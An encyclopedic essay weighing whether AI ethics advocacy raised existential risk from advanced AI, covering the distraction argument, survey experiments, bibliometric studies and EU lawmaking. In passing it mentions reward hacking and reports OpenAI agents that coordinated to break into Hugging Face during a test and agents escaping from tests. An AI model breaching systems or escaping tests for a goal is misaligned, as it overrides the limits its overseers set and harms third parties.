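# Has AI ethics advocacy pushed policies that increase existential risk from advanced AI?

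## Who are the AI ethics and AI safety communities, and what would show that one raised existential risk?

AI ethics and AI safety are overlapping fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. The AI ethics community works mainly on harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. The AI safety community works mainly on preventing catastrophe from highly capable AI, including catastrophe caused by humans losing control of it. The worst outcomes it considers are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

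Some people who fear an existential catastrophe from AI argue that ethics advocates have made one more likely by backing the wrong policies or blocking the right ones. No single author appears to have set out the whole charge. Anyone assessing it has to piece it together from different writers' complaints about different laws, and a writer who makes one of these complaints may well reject the others. Many ethics advocates deny the charge, and some make the reverse charge, that talk of extinction advertises the power of the technology. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists this among the ways companies profit from the extinction narrative, since a belief that AI will be extremely powerful attracts investment and feeds a global race to build it.

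### Founding concerns and policy requests

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen to humanity once machines surpassed human intelligence. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that question into engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, heavily influenced the field. Safety researchers work at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

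AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. A founding result is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru the Distributed AI Research Institute. Another well-known group, the AI Now Institute, concentrates on corporate power. According to Roytburg and Miller, when an AI system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see the output of a social system with old inequities already built into it and ask whose values the objective served.

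The two sides also disagree about how likely it is that someone will build autonomous agents that nobody can control, which Bristow and colleagues call arguably one of the root differences between them. People on the safety side generally expect this to happen eventually, while people on the ethics side put the chance of it happening in the foreseeable future close to zero. This disagreement contributes to disputes over urgency, funding and regulation. It also matters for the claim that ethics advocacy has raised existential risk, because an advocate who thinks the catastrophe is all but impossible has no reason to ask how a policy affects its likelihood, and so could change that likelihood without noticing. The two sides also differ in their values, regardless of the odds they give. Safety research mainly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while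 ethics research focuses first on those who bear the heaviest burdens.

Ethics groups typically ask for audits of automated decisions, impact assessments, a right to appeal, and limits on facial recognition and data collection. Safety groups typically ask for tests for dangerous capabilities before release, protection of models against theft, reports of serious incidents and, in some cases, a halt to development.

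These requests correspond roughly to two styles of law. Use-based regulation applies when someone uses an AI system for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Such laws often target algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome between protected groups that result from an automated system.

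Whether model-based regulation applies depends on properties of the model itself, such as its capabilities or the amount of computing used to train it. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires the largest of them to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It is a frontier safety law, meaning it puts duties on developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

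The kind of rules a law contains is only weak evidence of who wanted it. The European Union's AI Act has both use-based rules, such as duties for hiring software, and further duties for the largest general-purpose models. According to *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece in Transformer, both communities supported that act and the American executive order on AI, and both want mandatory evaluations. A critic therefore cannot assume that the ethics community was behind a use-based rule and blame that community for what followed.

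### Whom to count as an ethics advocate

Several of the organisations and people most active in AI policy do not fit either community well. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns on privacy and corporate power, but also for open software, a cause older than either field. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It has employed prominent ethics researchers, including Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni, and it has a commercial interest in keeping such models legal. Its defence of them may reflect both ethical concerns and that commercial interest.

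Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, became known for exposing predictive systems that do not work, which puts them close to the ethics community. But their doubts about strict controls on frontier models come largely from their forecast that AI will change society more slowly than the safety community expects. Civil rights and consumer groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports came to AI through their work on policing, credit, housing and product safety, and AI remains one of many subjects they work on.

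Bristow and colleagues treat the open-source community, start-up investors, large technology companies and libertarians as separate groups, and warn against sorting everyone into two camps. How a critic sorts these groups can determine whether they conclude that ethics advocates opposed a safety policy. For example, a company that hosts open models, two professors sceptical of superintelligence and a digital rights group might sign a letter against a frontier safety bill. A critic who counts all of them as ethics advocates would find ethics opposition to the bill, while one who counts only groups founded to work on present-day AI harms would find little or none.

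The label "AI safety" is no more clearly defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the term is best used for any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, though they concede that safety researchers often speak and act as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. Under their definition, work on bias, privacy and misinformation is safety work, and the charge that AI ethics advocacy raised existential risk would be a charge against part of the safety field itself.

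A large body of research labelled as AI safety has no particular connection with existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed safety papers, gathered up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as mislabelled examples, corrupted inputs and classifiers that fail on unusual cases. The review understates work on existential risk because its search favoured journals and indexed conferences over the online forums where much of that discussion takes place.

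Because no definition will settle these cases, the workable approach is to attribute each act to the organisation that carried it out and to classify each organisation the same way throughout. A critic who counts Hugging Face as an ethics group when blaming the community for open models must also count it as one when asking which ethics groups supported safety laws.

### How far apart the fields are

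In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, said in a talk that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks this is overstated but partly true. He had expected equal hostility on both sides, but found that calls for the other side to withdraw from the debate came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Häggström places himself on the safety side and based this finding on his own reading of the literature. The quarrel became much more public in spring 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

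Two research teams have since tried to measure how separate the two communities are. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same category, a higher share than when they shuffled the labels at random.

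Other numbers in the study suggest that the two fields are less separate than that figure implies. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, 51% had matched keywords from both lists. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. Such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to each other. Safety researchers are more closely connected to each other, at 23.6% of pairs. With chains of up to seven co-authorships, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

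Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But with shuffled labels the share was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the network's general structure rather than the split between ethics and safety. The results also depend on the keyword lists. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, and another team could reasonably have swapped them.

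Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers come from that field's two main conferences since 2018, and the safety papers come from the pair's earlier review, 35 laboratories and institutes, and individual researchers. They also sorted the papers by how each treats the other field: trying to discredit it, staying out of the dispute, acknowledging it politely while carrying on separately, or working through the disagreement to find common problems. They classed 95.4% as staying out, which they call disengagement.

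The share is so high that most papers in the class must simply be about something else, even though the word suggests a snub. A paper on a better fairness measure, for example, has little reason to discuss loss of control. A language model sorted the papers, and a human check of 272 papers found respectable but imperfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 on one dimension and 0.62 on the other, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

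In the small remainder, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 26 ethics papers as confrontational, and their percentages imply about six on the safety side. Of the papers that work through the disagreement, 38 came from safety and 21 from ethics. These counts support Häggström's impression of who attacks whom, but the 26 confrontational papers make up about 1.5% of the ethics half. Of 1,254 coded instances in which papers in the remainder took a position on a particular risk or safeguard, 70.89% were endorsements and 1.36% were objections.

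The two fields' subject matter overlaps more than their dispute suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, poor documentation of training data, malicious use and weak governance. Workplace management by algorithm and recourse against automated decisions received much attention only in the ethics papers, while self-improving systems and outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signals appeared almost only in the safety papers. Over the years, the language of safety papers has also become more like that of ethics papers, although the researchers acknowledge that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

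This evidence is of limited use in judging the charge. Two fields that seldom read each other's work could well propose conflicting rules, and Roytburg and Miller believe the split has already reached policy. They point to an international report on AI safety that largely neglects bias, and to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which leaves out catastrophic risk. Neither example shows that the split changed a decision. Both teams counted academic papers, but the charge concerns lobbying, testimony and votes, and a professor who never cites the other field may have no influence on any of these.

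### Four links

To say that ethics advocacy raised existential risk is to make a claim about cause and effect, and it holds only if four things are true:

1. Ethics advocates sought a policy.
2. Their effort changed a decision.
3. The decision changed conduct that matters for advanced AI.
4. Existential risk rose compared with what would otherwise have happened.

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require developers to test frontier models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Ethics groups campaign to replace the tests with an outside audit for discrimination. The sponsor rewrites the bill and says publicly that the groups persuaded her, and the governor signs it. The leading developer now holds back each new model for two months while the auditors work.

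The first three links are established, since the groups put their demand in writing, the sponsor credited them with the change, and the release dates moved. A critic might conclude from these links alone that the campaign deprived the state of a safety law.

But suppose the governor had promised to veto the original bill, so that without the campaign there would have been no law. The developer would still have tested for dangerous capabilities voluntarily, but in a hurry, and would have released its models two months earlier. The audit gives its testers time to finish. Suppose we measure existential risk by the chance that a model is released with an undetected dangerous capability, and that this chance is 1% under the original bill, 3% under the audit law and 4% with no law. The campaign then cut the risk by a quarter, from 4% to 3%, although the risk is still three times what it would have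 been under the original bill. Since the original bill would have been vetoed, the right comparison is with no law, and the claim fails at the fourth link.

In practice nobody knows for certain what the governor would have done. If the original bill had a probability p of becoming law, then the expected risk without the campaign, in percentage points, is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p.

This is lower than the 3% under the audit law only if p is greater than one third. A critic who accepts these numbers therefore has to show that the original bill had more than a one-in-three chance of passing, not just that it was the better bill.

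Other changes to the story would break an earlier link. If industry lobbyists had already persuaded the sponsor to drop the testing duty, the second link would fail, no matter how hard the ethics groups campaigned. The third link would fail if developers had been commissioning the same audits anyway.

We have to compare a policy with its likely alternative because every law that passes falls short of the best one imaginable. If the standard were an ideal policy, safety groups would also count as having raised existential risk, since they too accept compromises to get bills passed. Researchers reason similarly about technologies when they discuss marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the same instructions are in any library.

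None of the four links depends on intent. A rule can make extinction more or less likely whether the advocate backing it cares a great deal about extinction or thinks the whole subject absurd. A scornful remark about safety researchers is therefore not evidence of harm, and good intentions don't rule harm out. Motive matters for how much blame someone deserves, and perhaps for predicting what they will do next, but those are separate questions.

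The fourth link will nearly always be the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe existential risk directly or see what would have happened otherwise. People can observe things like the length of a testing period, the security around a model, or the text of a bill before and after an amendment, but connecting these to the chance of catastrophe depends on argument.

### Seven routes to harm

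Critics have described seven ways in which ethics advocacy could raise existential risk.

- Delay: by calling warnings of extinction a distraction, ethics advocates slowed the response to a real danger.
- Blocked bills: ethics groups opposed frontier safety laws, or bargained away their strongest parts.
- Political backlash: laws against algorithmic discrimination, and the habit of presenting fairness and safety as one cause, provoked politicians and companies into attacking AI rules of every kind, including through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
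- Spread of open models: advocates who defended open-weight models in order to limit corporate power helped to put dangerous capabilities beyond anyone's ability to recall them.
- Obstructed research: rules on bias, privacy and audits make it harder for safety researchers to get the data and access they need, or use up the time of the people who test models.
- Distorted training: rules against biased output push developers to train models to say what is acceptable in place of what the models' own information supports, and a model that has learned to mislead in one area may do so in others.
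- A badly aimed slowdown: rules that burden everyday applications or careful developers, and leave the most reckless builders of frontier models alone, hand the lead to the people least likely to use it safely.

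## Did calling extinction warnings a distraction delay action on them?

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), includes the question of whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Within days, more than 2,000 people had signed it, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

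The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru, Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. The four compared a language model to a parrot because, in their view, it strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. They objected to the letter, and in their reply they made what people now call the distraction argument, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing.

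### What the distraction argument claims

Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), published the reply on 31 March. The four authors listed three present harms they thought the letter ignored: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They traced the letter's fears to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and called this view a dangerous ideology.

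Part of their argument is that someone who hears a lot about "powerful digital minds" may come to think of the machine as the thing that acts, and stop asking what the company behind it chose to do. The Contrarian's September 2026 essay *The Other AIs* applies the term "accountability sink" to superintelligence. The term comes from the writer Dan Davies and means a place where an organisation can send blame so that nobody is held responsible.

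The four authors called for laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model architectures, label synthetic media and be accountable for what their products produce. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology executives should not make decisions about AI development, and they denied that the race to build ever larger systems was inevitable. But they did not endorse the pause. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have.

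The laboratories kept training models, and they had strong commercial reasons to do so. There is no sign that any of them continued because four researchers had criticised the letter.

The same circle of critics has kept making the argument as AI has improved. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as a con that makes someone money. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Bender objected to how news outlets covering the story decided who counted as an expert. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* carries her complaint and adds that boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's awesome power. That month the news site Zeteo commissioned a pair of essays on the warnings. Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, wrote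 the sceptical one, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the other.

Gebru has also accused AI executives of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In an interview on 1 October 2026 for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she said that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market unreliable systems as superintelligent and then lobby to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing law. Two months later she told CNN, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and corporate power.

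### Does extinction talk sell AI and feed the race?

If extinction warnings speed up AI development, people who discredit them may be lowering existential risk rather than raising it. The claim that warnings speed up development therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the claim that dismissing them delayed action.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes one version of the distraction argument from a June 2023 *Nature* editorial. The journal's editors made the same argument about investment and a global race that Bristow and colleagues describe. They added that the race weakens calls for regulation and produces new military AI, which makes a catastrophic war more likely.

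Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment soared (funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion), but they find no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and frightened the people who then warned about extinction. They add that extra investment need not reduce work on present harms. The second author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral party, but its objection about cause and effect is still a good one.

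There is better evidence for an earlier version of the effect. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in the subject, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If that is right, warnings about superintelligence helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. But this is one man's recollection, and it concerns what a small circle of founders and investors read before 2016. Gebru and Bender mostly attack warnings that reach voters and legislators, who may respond by restricting AI.

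Both sides found new material in the events of autumn 2026. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings make terrible marketing, because they prompt politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the laboratories need rapid growth to justify their valuations and go public. An essay in The Contrarian draws the opposite conclusion from the same events, arguing that awe attracts funding and that a slowdown might give some companies extra time to build up profits before they sell shares. Both accounts are possible, but if a boom and a slowdown both count as proof of salesmanship, nothing the companies do could disprove the theory.

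AI executives also disagree about extinction warnings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, dismissed the focus on extinction around the time of the British government's AI summit in November 2023. In September 2026 Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that a slowdown would let a few large firms dictate the pace to everyone else. If extinction warnings were simply good for business, these executives would have little reason to play them down.

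### The "autocomplete" view and the left

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 AI safety paper, lists "discourse impairment" as a separate type of risk, in which people and institutions fail to deal with an existential threat because they cannot discuss it properly. The subject might become partisan, or people might take it less seriously than they should because they associate it with science fiction. Safety researchers could also impair discussion themselves by keeping their findings secret for fear of spreading dangerous information.

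Dan Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, early 2026) makes the fullest case that something like this has happened. He argues that much of the intellectual left has settled on the view that a language model is fancy autocomplete, and so treats questions about what AI can do, now or later, as closed. He quotes versions of this view from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books*, *n+1* and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. He says Bender is probably the person most responsible, and notes that the parrots paper has about 8,000 citations.

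According to Kagan-Kans, readers have mistaken a philosophical claim for an empirical one. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning strings of words with no connection to the things they describe, cannot in principle learn meaning. If that is true, no improvement in performance could refute it. But Bender's argument does not support the conclusion that a system without understanding can't do much, and it implies very little about how dangerous the system is. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test, and the break-in happened whether or not the agents understood anything.

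Kagan-Kans criticizes the left as a movement, which is far larger than the ethics community, and he does not claim that anyone raised the risk of extinction. He worries that the left will lose political influence, and that people who think AI is fake will wait for the bubble to burst instead of regulating AI or preparing for it. His argument supports a claim about existential risk only if Bender's view made left-wing readers less worried, those readers then put less pressure on politicians, the politicians acted later as a result, and the delay made a catastrophe more likely.

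His quotations partly support the first step. They show that magazine writers repeat something close to Bender's view, but not that the writers would have taken advanced AI seriously without her. He also reports two other reasons for disbelief, either of which would produce sceptics without her influence. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer, told him that the technology industry lost credibility during its years of enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University pointed out that executives say their product might destroy the world and then keep building it, which makes newcomers doubt that the executives mean it.

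The weakest step in the argument is from influencing readers to influencing politicians. Kagan-Kans thinks left-of-centre politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, are responding to AI better than the intellectuals are. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Kagan-Kans that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do and do not dismiss it.

Kagan-Kans also thinks the right is more alert than the left to AI's dangers, but conservatives are less united than that suggests. *The Left’s disingenuous attacks on AI data centers*, published in the Washington Examiner in March 2026, dismissed fear of superintelligence as a left-wing talking point.

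The journalist Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cites the 2023 actors' and screenwriters' strikes, local campaigns that have stopped data centres, state laws with majority support, and polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) quotes similar Pew figures, with 16% of Americans expecting AI to be good for society and 40% expecting it to be bad. Merchant suspects that accusations of ignorance are an attempt to change the terms of the debate. On the Tech Won't Save Us episode *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson*, Jackson took up his suggestion that such claims had spread while Anthropic was raising money.

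Merchant shows that the left is working on AI issues, but the victories he cites concern jobs, energy and the use of artists' work. None was a response to the possibility of developers losing control of a highly capable system, so he does not answer the charge of delay.

Catherine Bracy leads TechEquity, an advocacy group whose Californian coalition includes more than 40 labour, civil rights, consumer and privacy organisations, yet in *The Critics are Right* she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She writes that anyone working on AI policy on the left has to admit the dismissive view is widespread, and she calls it a political liability because nobody can build a movement around a technology they have already declared unimportant. But she also says her coalition has always worked on the assumption that AI will have profound effects. If so, the dismissive view did not stop the organised groups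 from lobbying. Bracy thinks they failed to reach the public because they lacked money and tended to talk about "algorithmic bias" when people were worrying about their children.

### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

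Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

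The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
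|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
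| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. The only evidence of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the impact that participants expected from immediate harms. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

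The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they are not evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that a legislature or a foundation might neglect present harms even if individuals don't. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false.

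More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. The charge of delay is instead that calling such talk a distraction reduced concern about extinction. To test that, researchers would have to show some people the argument that extinction warnings are hype, show others nothing, and compare the two groups' support for a policy such as a frontier safety law. No published experiment appears to have done this.

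Hoes and Gilardi's public data could show whether headlines about present harms make people less worried about extinction. They plot the ratings of all four groups in their third experiment but don't estimate this effect. The result might not apply to calling extinction warnings a distraction, though, because a headline about biased hiring software differs from an argument that fear of extinction is a con.

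In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This suggests that hearing the case for extinction risk can raise newcomers' estimates, and anyone who skipped the talk because of the distraction argument would have missed that case. But the audience had chosen to come, and one of the researchers was the speaker.

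*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests, however, that extinction warnings would have struggled even if nobody had called them a distraction. It argues, partly from tests of messages on 1,063 people, that the warnings have failed to produce a lasting public movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

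Many Americans accepted the warnings even though critics called them a distraction. In July 2023, soon after the dispute over the pause letter, 70% of the 1,001 American voters in a YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Did officials borrow the argument?

The distraction argument could have delayed action through its effect on public opinion. Officials and lobbyists might also have used it to argue against rules for frontier models.

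Calling extinction warnings a distraction did not keep governments idle in 2023, when the argument was at its loudest. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, recounts that discussion of existential risk from AI reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, before the British government held its summit. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. The large reversal came in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the order.

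Opponents of frontier rules use similar language. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", executives who want the government to protect them from competition. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation.

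None of these men needed to get the idea from an ethics scholar. Economists have written about regulatory capture since the 1970s, and the economist Bruce Yandle devised the story of the Baptists and bootleggers in 1983. Andreessen could hardly have seen the ethics community as an ally, since his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed in October 2023, lists "tech ethics" alongside "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas. The accusation that extinction warnings serve someone's interests also appears in other unlikely places. Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) comes from the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, and its writer relies on Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models.

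Sacks and Gebru also mean nearly opposite things by regulatory capture. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants burdensome state laws because they would drive out small competitors, so he wants fewer of them. Gebru thinks the companies want to regulate themselves to escape existing laws, and she wants those laws enforced. Her argument gives legislators a reason to distrust voluntary promises, but no reason to leave the companies unregulated.

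Clegg's argument was much closer to that of the ethics scholars. He said that present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative, futuristic predictions, much as Gebru had been for months. Ethics scholars had made the argument respectable, which benefited a company that wanted few restrictions on its models. This is the best example of the borrowing that critics suspect, but it would count as delay only if it had changed an official's mind, and nobody has identified an official whose mind it changed.

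### Calls for a pause in autumn 2026

The left-wing politicians who should have been most exposed to the "autocomplete" view ended up making stronger demands than those in the 2023 letter. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems, halt advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that reining in frontier laboratories and pausing their work should be Congress's top priority. Sanders urged the incoming Democratic majority to do the same, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

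Some critics on the left have not changed their position. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the November alarm by denying that superintelligence was coming, and said the danger lay in "technofascists". Gebru, a leading ethics scholar, has openly criticised legislation meant to restrain frontier development. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she complains that politicians react to company press releases without consulting mathematicians, that Sanders's bills follow the announcements faster and faster, and that the haste produces badly drafted laws. Sanders, the best-known progressive in Congress, has pressed ahead despite her criticism.

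His example suggests that her influence over such decisions is small, though it doesn't prove that it always was. Progressives seem to have been responding mainly to events, but perhaps they would have introduced a bill like this in 2024 if the magazines they read had taken the subject more seriously. The calls for a pause came after agents had escaped from tests, an OpenAI model had solved a famous mathematical problem and Coxon had resigned, none of which had happened in 2024. In May 2026, The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* had similarly predicted that a developed left-wing politics of AI would have to wait until the technology changed the economy more drastically.

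An earlier bill would also have needed votes from Republicans, who are unlikely to read *n+1*. They controlled the House of Representatives throughout 2024 and both chambers of Congress from January 2025. The distraction argument could have prevented a federal pause in those years only if it was what stopped Republicans from voting for one.

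## Did ethics groups weaken or block rules for the most capable models?

The distraction argument could delay a law only by changing people's minds. Lobbying influences laws more directly, and it is documented in letters, lists of supporters and amended bills. The European Union and California both had to decide whether to regulate how people use AI, the models themselves, or both, and their records show what ethics groups asked for.

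### Europe's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, it sorted AI systems by intended use. Software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers counted as high-risk, so its makers would have to document and test it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it did not count as high-risk, and its developer would have avoided most of these duties. If a bank adapted the model to judge loan applications, the duties would fall on the bank.

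In April 2023, about two weeks after DAIR's reply to the pause letter, many of the best-known ethics scholars asked the EU to change this, though an advocate who cared only about biased hiring and lending might have been content with it. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that the original developers of general-purpose models should have duties of their own. The AI Now Institute, which Amba Kak runs, published the brief.

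Their main argument is that a model's developer can fix faults that the company selling a product built on it usually can't. A model can pick up prejudices and private details, such as phone numbers and medical documents, from its training data and pass them on to every product that uses it. The company selling the product usually can't inspect that data or see what the developer failed to test. Rules that apply only to the product therefore put the duty on a company that can't carry it out, while the developer profits.

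The member states' governments had already agreed on a version that gave developers some duties but exempted those whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses and who had no good reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues compared this disclaimer to the privacy notices websites use to obtain consent, which seldom inform anyone. They wanted "rigorous diligence, validation, and scrutiny" of models before release and warned legislators not to write a few narrow benchmarks into law, because developers could then pass the tests without making their models safer.

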